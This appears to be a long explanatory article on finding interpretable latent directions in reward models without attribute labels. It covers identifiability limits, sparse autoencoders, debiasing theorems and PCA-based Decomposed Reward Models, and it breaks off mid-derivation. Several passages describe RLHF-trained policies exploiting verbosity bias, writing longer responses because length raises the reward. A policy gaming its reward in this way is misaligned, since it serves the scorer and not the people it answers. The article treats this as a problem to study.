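# Finding latent directions in reward models without human labels

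## What is a latent direction in a reward model, and what counts as "without human labels"?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model being trained (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

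A latent direction is a vector in a network's activation space along which some property of the response, such as its length or politeness, seems to vary. Researchers study whether these directions can reveal the factors behind a reward model's score when nobody has named those factors in advance.

### From language model to reward model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one input is an activation. In an ordinary language model a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Engineers make a reward model by taking that matrix away and putting a single vector in its place. *Training language models to follow instructions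 with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes exactly this operation on GPT-3, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes the same design on a 72-billion-parameter model, with a linear predictor on top of the last hidden layer. The score is then

r = w_r · h + b

where h is the final activation, w_r is the reward head and b is a constant. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual choice for h is the activation at the last real token, by which point the network has processed the whole response. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models that many studies use, h and w_r each hold 4,096 numbers.

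The training data are preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label recording which one the labeller chose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model converts the rewards of two responses, r_A and r_B, into the probability that A is preferred to B, P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

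As a toy example, suppose the activation has only two numbers, the first of which grows with the helpfulness of the response and the second with its length. Let w_r = (1.0, 0.5) and b = 0.2. A labeller prefers response A, with activation (2.0, 1.0), to response B, with activation (1.0, 1.4).

- r_A = 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.7
- r_B = 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.9
- P(A over B) = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, so the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37

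If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17. Because the labeller chose A, gradient descent moves w_r along the difference vector h_A − h_B = (1.0, −0.4), scaled by 0.31, the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. One step at a learning rate of 1 gives w_r ≈ (1.31, 0.38). The gap between the two rewards widens to 1.16, and the probability the model gives to A rises to 0.76. In full training, gradient descent also updates the layers below, so the activations change too.

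The constant b cancelled out of the comparison, so adding 5 to both scores would change nothing. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the shift may even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 2.7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and we can't compare it with a reward of 1.9 on another prompt.

The update also shows how a reward head is built from its training pairs. Li and colleagues prove that, when the network's layers are frozen and the penalty on the head is fixed, the best head is an average of the pairs' difference vectors, up to a rescaling that the penalty imposes. Each vector is weighted by the probability that the head still gets that pair wrong.

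### What a single score hides

A third response, C, has activation (1.0, 3.0), so it is no more helpful than B and much longer than either A or B. Its reward is 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 2.7, the same as A's. Leaving the constant aside, helpfulness accounts for 80% of A's score but only 40% of C's, with length making up the other 60%. The total reward alone doesn't show this difference. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 40–60 split to illustrate verbosity bias, the tendency of RLHF-trained models to write more than they need to because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores.

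The preference label does not help here. In the worked pair, the weight on length fell from 0.5 to 0.38 because A was the shorter response, although the labeller expressed no view about length. Some information is also lost before training starts. Wang and colleagues note that when dataset builders convert ratings into choices, a pair rated 1 against 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 against 3. Labellers also disagree, and those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

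This matters more when a policy is trained on the scores than when people only read them. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the prompts had no human labels, and the policy was trained to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started from. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't depend on which quality earned the reward, so if adding length is the easiest way to raise the reward, the policy will learn to write longer responses.

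There is good evidence that reward models' scores depend on factors that nobody labelled. Christian (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to value-laden questions. The study found large differences between models with similar training objectives, as well as biases toward certain identity groups that could pass to the policies trained on them. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced some of the differences to the underlying language model. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama, which the same developer trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom".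 The researchers found the same split in the pretrained models' word probabilities, and again when they trained their own reward models on identical data. So the preference data does not fully determine what a reward model rewards, and inspecting it would not have revealed the difference.

### Properties as directions

The score alone doesn't reveal the reasons behind it, so the obvious place to look for them is the activation. The working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, states in two parts. The projection v · h of an activation h onto a direction v approximately measures how strongly a concept is present, and adding a multiple of v to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis applies this to all concepts,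 and the weak version to some.

The weak version of the hypothesis has decent support. Linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a model's activations, succeed across many models and concepts, and researchers can steer a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations. But there are counterexamples, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that a direction that steers a model toward refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and this caution applies to every method in this field.

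The toy example simplified things by giving each property its own coordinate. In a residual stream, nothing singles out the coordinates, and one could rotate the whole space without changing the computation. A single coordinate often responds to several unrelated concepts. Networks may also encode more properties than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles and a reading along one picks up traces of others. Researchers therefore search for directions instead of relying on single coordinates, which is difficult because there are infinitely many directions to choose from.

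A reward model does offer one landmark that a chat model lacks. Suppose the final activation is a sum of directions φ_i with strengths α_i. Then

r ≈ Σ α_i (w_r · φ_i) + b

and the product w_r · φ_i is the reward that one unit of property i brings. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, builds every tool on projections of this kind, with one fixed vector w_r where a chat model would have tens of thousands of vocabulary scores. A direction at right angles to w_r contributes nothing. The vector from C to A in the example, (1.0, −2.0), is one: the response becomes more helpful and shorter, and the reward stays at 2.7. A reward model may represent a property perfectly clearly and give it no weight, so finding a direction and finding a *reason for the score* are different achievements.

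The sum above holds at the last layer. Directions from earlier layers still pass through the rest of the network, which is not linear, and Nadaf warns that a component's share in such a sum can differ from the effect of removing it. The choice of layer also matters. Nadaf projected each layer of Skywork, a Llama-based reward model, onto w_r and found that the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through the network. Earlier layers may still hold the same information along a different vector, since w_r was fitted to the last layer. Li and colleagues' results suggest this, though for a frozen vision-language model, where a new head on an intermediate layer beat one on the last layer by 5.8 points of benchmark accuracy.

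### Buying the names: ArmoRM

The straightforward way to get named directions is to collect ratings for each name. Wang and colleagues did this with ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model). They assembled eight datasets in which raters had scored responses on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability. They then froze the layers of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted a linear regression from its final activation to the 19 ratings. This gives each objective its own weight vector, which takes its name from the question the raters answered.

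A second network, the gate, takes the prompt as input and sets 19 non-negative weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a maths problem. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ordinary preference pairs. The whole system scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model whose layers it reused, so having readable parts did not reduce accuracy here.

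ArmoRM is the natural benchmark for label-free methods, but an imperfect one. Some of its attribute labels come from people (200 annotators in the United States rated one dataset) and others from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept near-duplicate objectives separate because different judges had used different rubrics. Most of the objectives also correlated strongly with verbosity, so the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset. A direction with an attribute label may therefore measure more than its name suggests.

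### What a method may use instead

Researchers usually avoid using attribute ratings because ratings from people are expensive to collect and ratings from a language model can carry that model's biases. The phrase "without human labels" covers a range of practices.

The strictest methods use only activations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) introduces SARM, which first trains a sparse autoencoder on a general text corpus. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and training it requires no judgments of responses. A method that also uses the reward head can take the dot product of w_r with each dictionary vector and rank the vectors by how much reward they add.

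Other methods need pairs of responses but no record of which one a person chose. Consistency search looks for a direction on which two opposed answers get opposite readings. Constructed comparisons also set which response should score higher. Li and colleagues, for example, take a caption from the web, change one fact in it (a red fence becomes blue), and train the model to score the original higher. Humans contribute by deciding what to edit.

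Methods that use preference labels rely on much more human judgement. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtract the activation of the rejected response from that of the chosen one for about 550,000 pairs. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions along which these differences vary most, and call the result Decomposed Reward Models. No pair is labelled as being about safety or humour. Latent-factor reward models, which learn several hidden scores instead of one, also use preference-labelled pairs, as does SARM when it fits a reward head to its dictionary.

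Some methods also use a small number of examples from people. Luo and colleagues fit the mixture of their directions to a new user from a small set of that user's choices. A concept direction is the average difference in activations between texts that show some named quality and texts that don't. Someone has to sort or write those texts, which amounts to labelling attributes on a small scale. A language model can also supply the names. Barez and colleagues describe pipelines that gather the inputs on which a dictionary entry is most active and infer from them what the entry stands for. No person labels anything in these pipelines, but the model that makes the judgement learned from people.

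| Input to the discovery step | Methods |
|---|---|
| Activations only | Sparse autoencoder (training the dictionary) |
| Activations and the reward head | Reward lens, component attribution, ranking of dictionary features |
| Pairs without a recorded choice | Consistency search, constructed comparisons |
| Preference labels, no attribute labels | Decomposed Reward Models, SARM (reward head), latent-factor reward models |
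| A handful of attribute or user examples | Concept directions, Decomposed Reward Models (fitting a new user) |
| Descriptions written by a language model | Automatic naming of dictionary features |
| *For contrast:* attribute labels in bulk | ArmoRM |

Several methods appear in more than one row, and such a method is easily described by only the stage that uses the fewest labels. Evaluation can also rely on labels. Luo and colleagues find their directions without attribute labels, but they learn that one tracks humour by testing it on a benchmark whose examples people had already sorted into categories such as humour and scientific rigour.

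The larger qualification is that both models Nadaf examines, Skywork and ArmoRM, learned from preference labels, as did two of the three networks from which Luo and colleagues take activations. A reward head's weights reflect the comparisons it was trained on, so a method that uses only activations and w_r still depends on human preferences indirectly. "Without labels" nearly always describes only the discovery step, even when the network was trained on labels. In part of Luo and colleagues' data, GPT models rather than people made the preference choices.

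One recent exception is *WildReward* (2026), which reports that reward models trained on the feedback users give in ordinary conversations, with no annotated pairs, match or beat conventional ones. This method needs no annotators but still uses human feedback. Li and colleagues come closest to removing both. They train their head on edited captions alone, following earlier work by Fan and colleagues that trained a text reward model to prefer a passage's real continuation to continuations of other passages. But Li and colleagues chose which layer to read by its accuracy on a benchmark with human labels. Training without labels also didn't stop unwanted features such as response length from influencing the score. With the same recipe, the score's correlation with length was −0.57 on a 2-billion-parameter network and +0.44 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

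## Can activations alone determine the directions, even in principle?

Activations alone cannot determine the directions. For any set of latent directions that reproduces a reward model's activations and scores, infinitely many other sets reproduce them equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of data, so that enough data would determine the values. Latent directions become identifiable only with an added restriction (for instance, that each response shows only a few properties) or further data (for instance, who gave each preference label). Several such additions work in theory, but it is much less clear that real reward models and preference datasets meet their conditions.

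### Two sets of directions, one score

Write the reward as r = eᵀVw, where e is the activation, the columns of V are the candidate directions, and w holds the reward that one unit of each direction brings. Now pick any invertible matrix R, replace V by VR, and replace w by R⁻¹w. The two changes cancel:

eᵀ(VR)(R⁻¹w) = eᵀVw

Every score and predicted preference stays the same. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a model that fits one V to many users, each with their own w. The data determine the space spanned by V's columns and the reward each user assigns, but not the columns themselves. A column's cosine similarity with a concept direction (how closely the two line up) can take any value depending on R.

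The toy reward model from the previous section had two directions, "helpful", (1, 0), and "long", (0, 1), with weights (1.0, 0.5). Rotating them by about 37 degrees gives the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the weights become (1.1, −0.2). The new directions are mixtures that one might call "helpful and long" and "long but unhelpful". Without the constant b, the rewards of the three responses break down as follows.

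| Response | "Helpful" | "Long" | "Helpful and long" | "Long but unhelpful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.42 | 0.08 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.80 | −0.10 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.86 | −0.36 | 2.5 |

With the original directions, length accounts for more than half of C's reward. With the rotated ones, the same model seems to reward substance and penalise padding. That sounds like a much better reward model, but the scores fit both descriptions equally well.

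Testing on new data doesn't help. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu et al., 2022) proves that predictors fitted by maximum likelihood to two sets of features give identical outputs if the features differ by an invertible linear map. A researcher can choose axes by a rule, such as taking the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. This makes the answer reproducible, but it doesn't make the axes correspond to helpfulness and length.

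### What the reward head and the preference labels add

Knowing the reward head w_r identifies one direction. In a model with 4,096 activation coordinates, that leaves 4,095 dimensions at right angles to w_r, which can be rotated among themselves without changing any score. Adding any vector from those dimensions to a candidate direction also gives another candidate with the same effect on the reward. So if one direction adds 0.3 to the reward per unit, infinitely many others do too.

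Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument about chat models, using a linear approximation of the layers above the one they steer. They also tested it on two models and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed classifiers' ratings of the output by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. This result is hard to interpret, because two sentiment vectors pointing in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54) also produced similar ratings, which could mean that neither steered the model much. The algebra is more convincing, and it is stronger for a reward model, which has a single output instead of a chat model's tens of thousands.

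Even preference labels determine the rewards for each prompt only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. This is because, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains, the Bradley–Terry model fixes relative rewards only among items that comparisons connect, and no preference pair connects one prompt to another.

Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, tends to cancel when one subtracts the activations for two responses to the same prompt. If the network's layers are frozen, the labels then don't constrain how w_r weights a topic direction, and a large weight there would reflect the starting point of training rather than anyone's preference. Prompt properties can still matter when they interact with properties of the response. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness, whose best level is presumably higher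 for a summary than for creative writing.

More complex models of choice introduce new ambiguities. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the model learn how noisy each response's reward is. Preference pairs then no longer determine the scale, because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same factor leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The method needs two additional judgements about single responses to fix the scale. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a model in which choices depend on both the sum of several objectives and how much they conflict. The data determine the sum and, with two objectives, also the conflict, up to scale and swapping the objectives' names. With three or more objectives, infinitely many rotations and reflections fit the data equally well.

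### The classical impossibility results

The rotation problem is much older than reward models. It arises in factor analysis, which explains observed variables as linear mixtures of hidden factors. If the factors are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so rotated factors explain the data just as well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains this by counting. With n observed variables, there are only about n²/2 covariances, which are too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the mixing matrix.

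Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent hidden factors. Independence is not enough to find these factors when they may be mixed nonlinearly. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted.

A 1952 construction by Georges Darmois shows why. It can start from any quantity, such as the reading on "helpful and long" from the table. The second quantity is the percentile of each response's length among all responses with the same reading. These percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100 whatever the reading is, so the two quantities are independent. Together they still determine the response's helpfulness and length. They therefore meet every requirement for being the hidden factors, and so would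 a pair built from any other starting quantity.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result about disentanglement, the goal of having each learned coordinate track one underlying factor. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the factors' distribution unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. The original and transformed factors generate exactly the same data, so a method that sees only the data can't distinguish them, and the representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

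The theorem covers arbitrary data, but Locatello and colleagues stress that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

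These results apply only partly to reward models. Assuming that properties correspond to straight directions rules out the curved transformations that the nonlinear results rely on. Rotations are still possible, however, and recognising a good answer without labels is still a practical problem.

### What can break the ambiguity

**Non-Gaussian factors.** If two independent factors are uniformly distributed, the data fill a square, and any rotation that tilts the square is visible. More generally, a mixture of independent factors tends to look more Gaussian than the factors themselves, so linear ICA searches for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that this recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale.

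ICA requires the factors to be independent, but the qualities of a response usually aren't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between the scores for truthfulness and for following instructions in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. ICA therefore can't be expected to return those two qualities as separate components.

**Sparsity.** If each response shows only a few of many possible properties, the activations lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and the directions can be found where those subspaces intersect. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sparse features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions. But *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery only under extreme sparsity, when almost no input has more than one active feature.

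*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires that features that occur together be nearly orthogonal and that any two features sometimes occur apart. It also shows that a stable dictionary is not enough, because with some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features on the same input. In the paper, "identifiable" means that separate training runs agree, which is necessary but not sufficient for finding the true features. Sparsity seems plausible for a property like refusing a request, but it seems a poor description of length or helpfulness, which every response has to some degree.

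Data from several environments can rule out many false solutions. If an observed variable, such as the time period, changes how the factors are distributed, the true factors must fit every period at once. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) points out that this variable must add information that is not already in the data, so one can't simply compute it from the activations.

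Suppose one labeller cares only about helpfulness, with weights (1, 0), and another cares only about length, with weights (0, 0.5). In the rotated basis, their weights become (0.8, −0.6) and (0.3, 0.4). Describing both labellers takes two non-zero weights with the original directions and four with the rotated ones, so a preference for sparse weights favours the original directions.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove a version of this idea for prediction tasks that share one set of factors. If each task depends on few factors, the sparsest predictors recover each factor individually, up to order and scale, even when the factors are correlated. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks with sufficiently varied weights.

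### Separating a bias from what people value

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to reward models. They divide the latent variables behind a text into spurious ones, such as flattery, and "bias-free" ones that should determine the reward. They ask only whether one can recover the bias-free variables as a block, rather than each variable separately.

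Their Theorem 1 assumes that a surrogate for the bias is available, meaning an observed variable S such as response length or the presence of a certain phrase. The spurious variables are defined as those that depend on S, and the bias-free ones as those that don't. Three conditions do most of the work:

- The latent variables and the text determine each other, so no information is lost in writing the text.
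- The bias-free variables are independent of S, though they may influence the spurious ones.
- S affects every aspect of the spurious variables. Any event that involves them must become more or less likely for some change in S.

The proof is by contradiction. The learned block must have the same distribution at every value of S. If it contained any trace of a spurious variable, then by the last condition some change in S would alter its distribution. Two values of S are enough, whereas earlier work by Kong and colleagues required at least 2n + 1 for n spurious variables. The proof also assumes that every combination of latent values can occur at every value of S. Using the exact word count as S would violate this assumption, because a 50-word response can't occur when S is 200.

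The conclusion is that the bias-free block is "subspace identifiable", meaning that the learned block is an invertible transformation of the true one, and so contains all of its information and nothing from the spurious variables. If the block consists of helpfulness and honesty, each learned coordinate may still mix the two, and Theorem 1 allows this mixing to be nonlinear. The result therefore doesn't identify or name individual directions. The block is also bias-free only relative to S, so a bias unrelated to length would stay in it, and thoroughness, which people value but which correlates with length, would drop out.

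Theorem 2 does without the surrogate and uses several labellers instead. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the latent variables plus independent noise. In the paper's example, one person relies on variables 1 to 4 and another on 3 to 5, so they share variables 3 and 4. The theorem says that this shared block is subspace identifiable if four assumptions hold:

- Different values of the model's parameters give different distributions of rewards, which is true of Gaussian noise, for example.
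- The texts vary along all the latent dimensions.
- The labellers' weights, taken together, also vary along all of them.
- Among labellers who rely on the same variables, the weights vary so freely that no fixed combination of those variables has any chance of cancelling out.

Ng and colleagues adapted the last assumption from Lachapelle and colleagues, who illustrate that a finite collection of weight vectors violates it. A panel of 40 contractors has only 40 weight vectors, so the theorem describes an unlimited population instead. The proof also requires the learned weights to be as sparse as the true ones and the learned shared block to be no larger than the true one, but in practice nobody knows the true sparsity or block size. The theorem also models rewards, whereas a preference label records only a choice.

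A corollary connects the shared block to values. The block equals the bias-free variables if every labeller relies on all of them and no spurious variable influences every labeller. If all the labellers like long answers, length is in the shared block, and nothing in the data marks it as a bias. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which applies to any method that learns only from people's choices, because such a method will treat a unanimous bias as a value. Conversely, if a single labeller is indifferent to humour, the block excludes it. The theorem therefore recovers what the labellers agree on, which is different from what people would endorse on reflection.

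The experiments all concern Theorem 1. On synthetic data with a two-valued surrogate, Ng and colleagues predicted the true block from the learned one and vice versa, with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 means perfect recovery. They then trained an encoder on text, used it to extract the bias-free block, and trained a reward model on that block with ordinary preference labels.

In one text experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to some answers so that agreement usually went with correctness during training, then weakened that link in the tests. In the worst test condition, their reward model chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 47% for an ordinary one. In the other experiment, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. Their model scored 60% in the worst case, and the ordinary one scored 31%. Random scoring gets 49%, so the method avoided being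 misled by these correlations but was still not very accurate.

Separating the blocks accounts for only the last five points of the improvement on the shoe reviews. A reward model trained on the new encoder's full output, including the spurious variables, reached 55%. Separation also cut a measure of reliance on the planted concepts from 0.42 to 0.15. In both cases the researchers had planted the bias themselves and knew what to use as a surrogate, which amounts to an attribute label for the one quality they wanted to remove. They did not test Theorem 2, the version closer to discovery without attribute labels. Their encoder also learns a new representation from text, so the experiments don't show that the same block exists as a set of directions inside an ordinary reward model.

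### When the data never separate two factors

Even if we knew the right directions, we might not be able to tell what people wanted if some combinations of factors never appeared in the preference pairs. Suppose that in the toy example the more helpful response is always longer by the same amount, so that every difference vector is a multiple of (1, 1). The weights (1.0, 0.5), (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5) then all predict the same choices. A penalty on large weights would lead to (0.75, 0.75), so the reward model would give length as much weight as helpfulness because of the penalty, not because of the labellers' choices.

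Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this using causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the preference label as its outcome, and ask when one can predict the label for texts nobody has compared. Three of their conditions matter most here. What people see must be unrelated to how they would judge it (unconfoundedness). The latent factors must include everything that affects the reward (latent sufficiency). Every combination of factor values must have some chance of appearing (latent positivity). The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several environments may allow weaker ones.

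To test the effect of missing combinations, they defined a reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They then trained Bradley–Terry models on UltraFeedback responses selected so that the two qualities correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6% on data like the training set, but from 64.5% to 57.8% on data where the two qualities were negatively correlated. No combination was strictly impossible in this experiment, so more data would in principle have solved the problem, but an ordinary test set would barely have revealed it.

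Leaving a factor out causes a different error. If labellers reward accuracy and accurate answers tend to be longer, a model with no variable for accuracy will attribute the reward to length. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that discovering the factors without labels makes this error more likely, since a method may pick up length or formatting instead of the quality that people responded to. Keeping only the few largest components of the activations carries the same risk, because it may discard a factor that affects the reward.

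Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask technical questions and prefer technical answers, so a model may learn that everyone who asks a technical question wants a technical answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. When each group of simulated users wrote only its own kind of prompt, all three reward models they tried, including one designed to ignore the type of prompt, scored below 55% on the other group's prompts. Accuracy improved once the training data contained some of the missing combinations of user group and prompt type, so they recommend deliberately varying these factors when collecting preference data.

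## What does principal component analysis of response differences recover?

Principal component analysis (PCA) of response differences recovers the directions along which the two responses in a pair tend to differ most. These need not be the directions people care about, because how much a quality varies between responses doesn't determine how much it influences people's choices. Decomposed Reward Models, the method that Luo and colleagues built on PCA, still does well on tests of qualities such as humour, but much of this success seems to come from the few labelled examples it uses after PCA and from the earlier training of the network that supplies the activations.

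### Wellbeing as a principal component

Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, used PCA to look for a value in a language model a year before Luo and colleagues did. They applied it to the utilitarianism part of the ETHICS dataset, for which crowdworkers wrote short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them. In one pair of scenarios, someone eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent capsule.

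Freire and colleagues turned each scenario into an embedding (a vector that summarises a text), rescaled the coordinates, and took the first principal component. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they could pick the more pleasant scenario 73.9% of the time using only positions along this one direction. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on all the dataset's labelled examples. The PCA method needed labels only for choosing which end of the component was pleasant and where to put the threshold.

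Freire and colleagues point out that the dataset itself provides some supervision. Its builders wrote the scenarios to isolate pleasantness, so pleasantness accounts for much of the difference between them. In a collection of business emails, the first component would presumably track something else. The 73.9% accuracy is also one of the better results from 14 models, five prompts and two ways of applying PCA. In the DeBERTa family, the first component was sometimes less accurate in larger models. A classifier that used labels to combine 300 components reached 81.8%, so the first component missed some of the information about wellbeing in the embeddings.

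Freire and colleagues applied PCA both to individual scenarios and to the difference between the two scenarios in a pair. Using differences worked slightly better on average, though they have little confidence in that advantage. Luo and colleagues also applied PCA to differences, but between responses to the same prompt.

### How Decomposed Reward Models work

The method has six steps.

1. Take the difference vector z = h_chosen − h_rejected for each preference pair, keeping the network fixed.
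2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The variance along any unit vector v is then vᵀΣv.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ. These are the vectors that Σ stretches without turning, so that Σv = sv, and the stretch factor s (the eigenvalue) is the variance along v. The eigenvector with the largest s is the first component. Each later one has the most variance available at right angles to those before it.
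4. Use each eigenvector as a reward head, with the score v · h. A network with 2,048 activation coordinates yields 2,048 heads.
5. Add the negative of each head. If v is an eigenvector then so is −v, and PCA gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Luo and colleagues keep 50 components and their negatives, which makes 100 heads.
6. Weight the heads with a few labelled pairs from a new user or a new task.

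The last step comes from Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, who developed it for a network with many trained reward heads. Each head m gets the weight

k_m = exp(−L_m) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

where L_m is the head's loss on the labelled pairs. Heads that predict these choices well get more weight, and the final reward is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. For L, Luo and colleagues use the average Bradley–Terry loss. Lee and colleagues had tried a loss of this kind and found that counting errors worked better. With ten examples from a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, error counts gave 71.3% accuracy and the logarithmic loss 62.3%, because one badly misjudged example can ruin a head's logarithmic loss. Luo and colleagues rescale the activations on the labelled pairs, which should reduce this problem.

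PCA itself takes less than a minute on ordinary processors, whereas training a reward model on the 8-billion-parameter Llama network takes one to two hours on a graphics card.

### Where the preference labels enter

Luo and colleagues present the method as a way to extract preferences from binary comparisons, but PCA makes almost no use of who won each comparison. Suppose a labeller changes their mind about a pair. Its difference vector changes from z to −z, and

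(−z)(−z)ᵀ = zzᵀ

so the average E[zzᵀ] stays exactly the same. One could reverse every label in the dataset, or assign them all by coin toss, without changing this matrix or its eigenvectors.

Some researchers who steer chat models already treat the order within each pair as irrelevant. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes giving each difference vector a random sign before PCA. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, offers a variant that subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both activations, which leaves z/2 and −z/2, so the data include both orders.

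Labels do affect the matrix if one subtracts the mean difference, μ = E[z], before computing it. Luo and colleagues use the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard software library, which do this. The covariance matrix is then

Σ = E[zzᵀ] − μμᵀ

and μ depends on the labels, because it is the average step from a rejected response to a chosen one. But the labels enter with a minus sign. Centring removes variance along the average direction of preference, so it can only move that direction down the ranking. In the extreme case where every chosen response differs from its rejected partner by the same vector, centring leaves nothing to find. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses this same case to show that the plain average of the differences recovers the vector exactly.

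The discovery step therefore needs pairs of responses but hardly needs the preference labels, which is less human input than Luo and colleagues' description implies. The labels matter more afterwards, when they set the sign and weight of each head. *EasySteer* also uses labels to set the sign of a component, by checking whether positive examples score higher on it than negative ones.

### Is the trained reward direction an eigenvector?

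If PCA ignores the choices, why should its components describe preferences? Luo and colleagues answer with a derivation that is meant to show that training a reward head also leads to an eigenvector of Σ. They start from the Bradley–Terry objective for a head w, with a penalty of strength λ on large weights:

J(w) = E[log σ(w · z)] − λ‖w‖²

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

E[(1 − σ(w · z)) z] = 2λw

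For small w · z, they replace 1 − σ(x) with 1/2 + cx, where c is a constant. They also assume that the difference vectors are centred, so the 1/2 term averages out. This leaves cΣw = 2λw, which looks like the definition of an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue 2λ/c.

The derivation fails because c is negative. The function σ(x) rises with x, so 1 − σ(x) falls, and its expansion is 1/2 − x/4. With c = −1/4 the equation becomes

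Σw = −8λw

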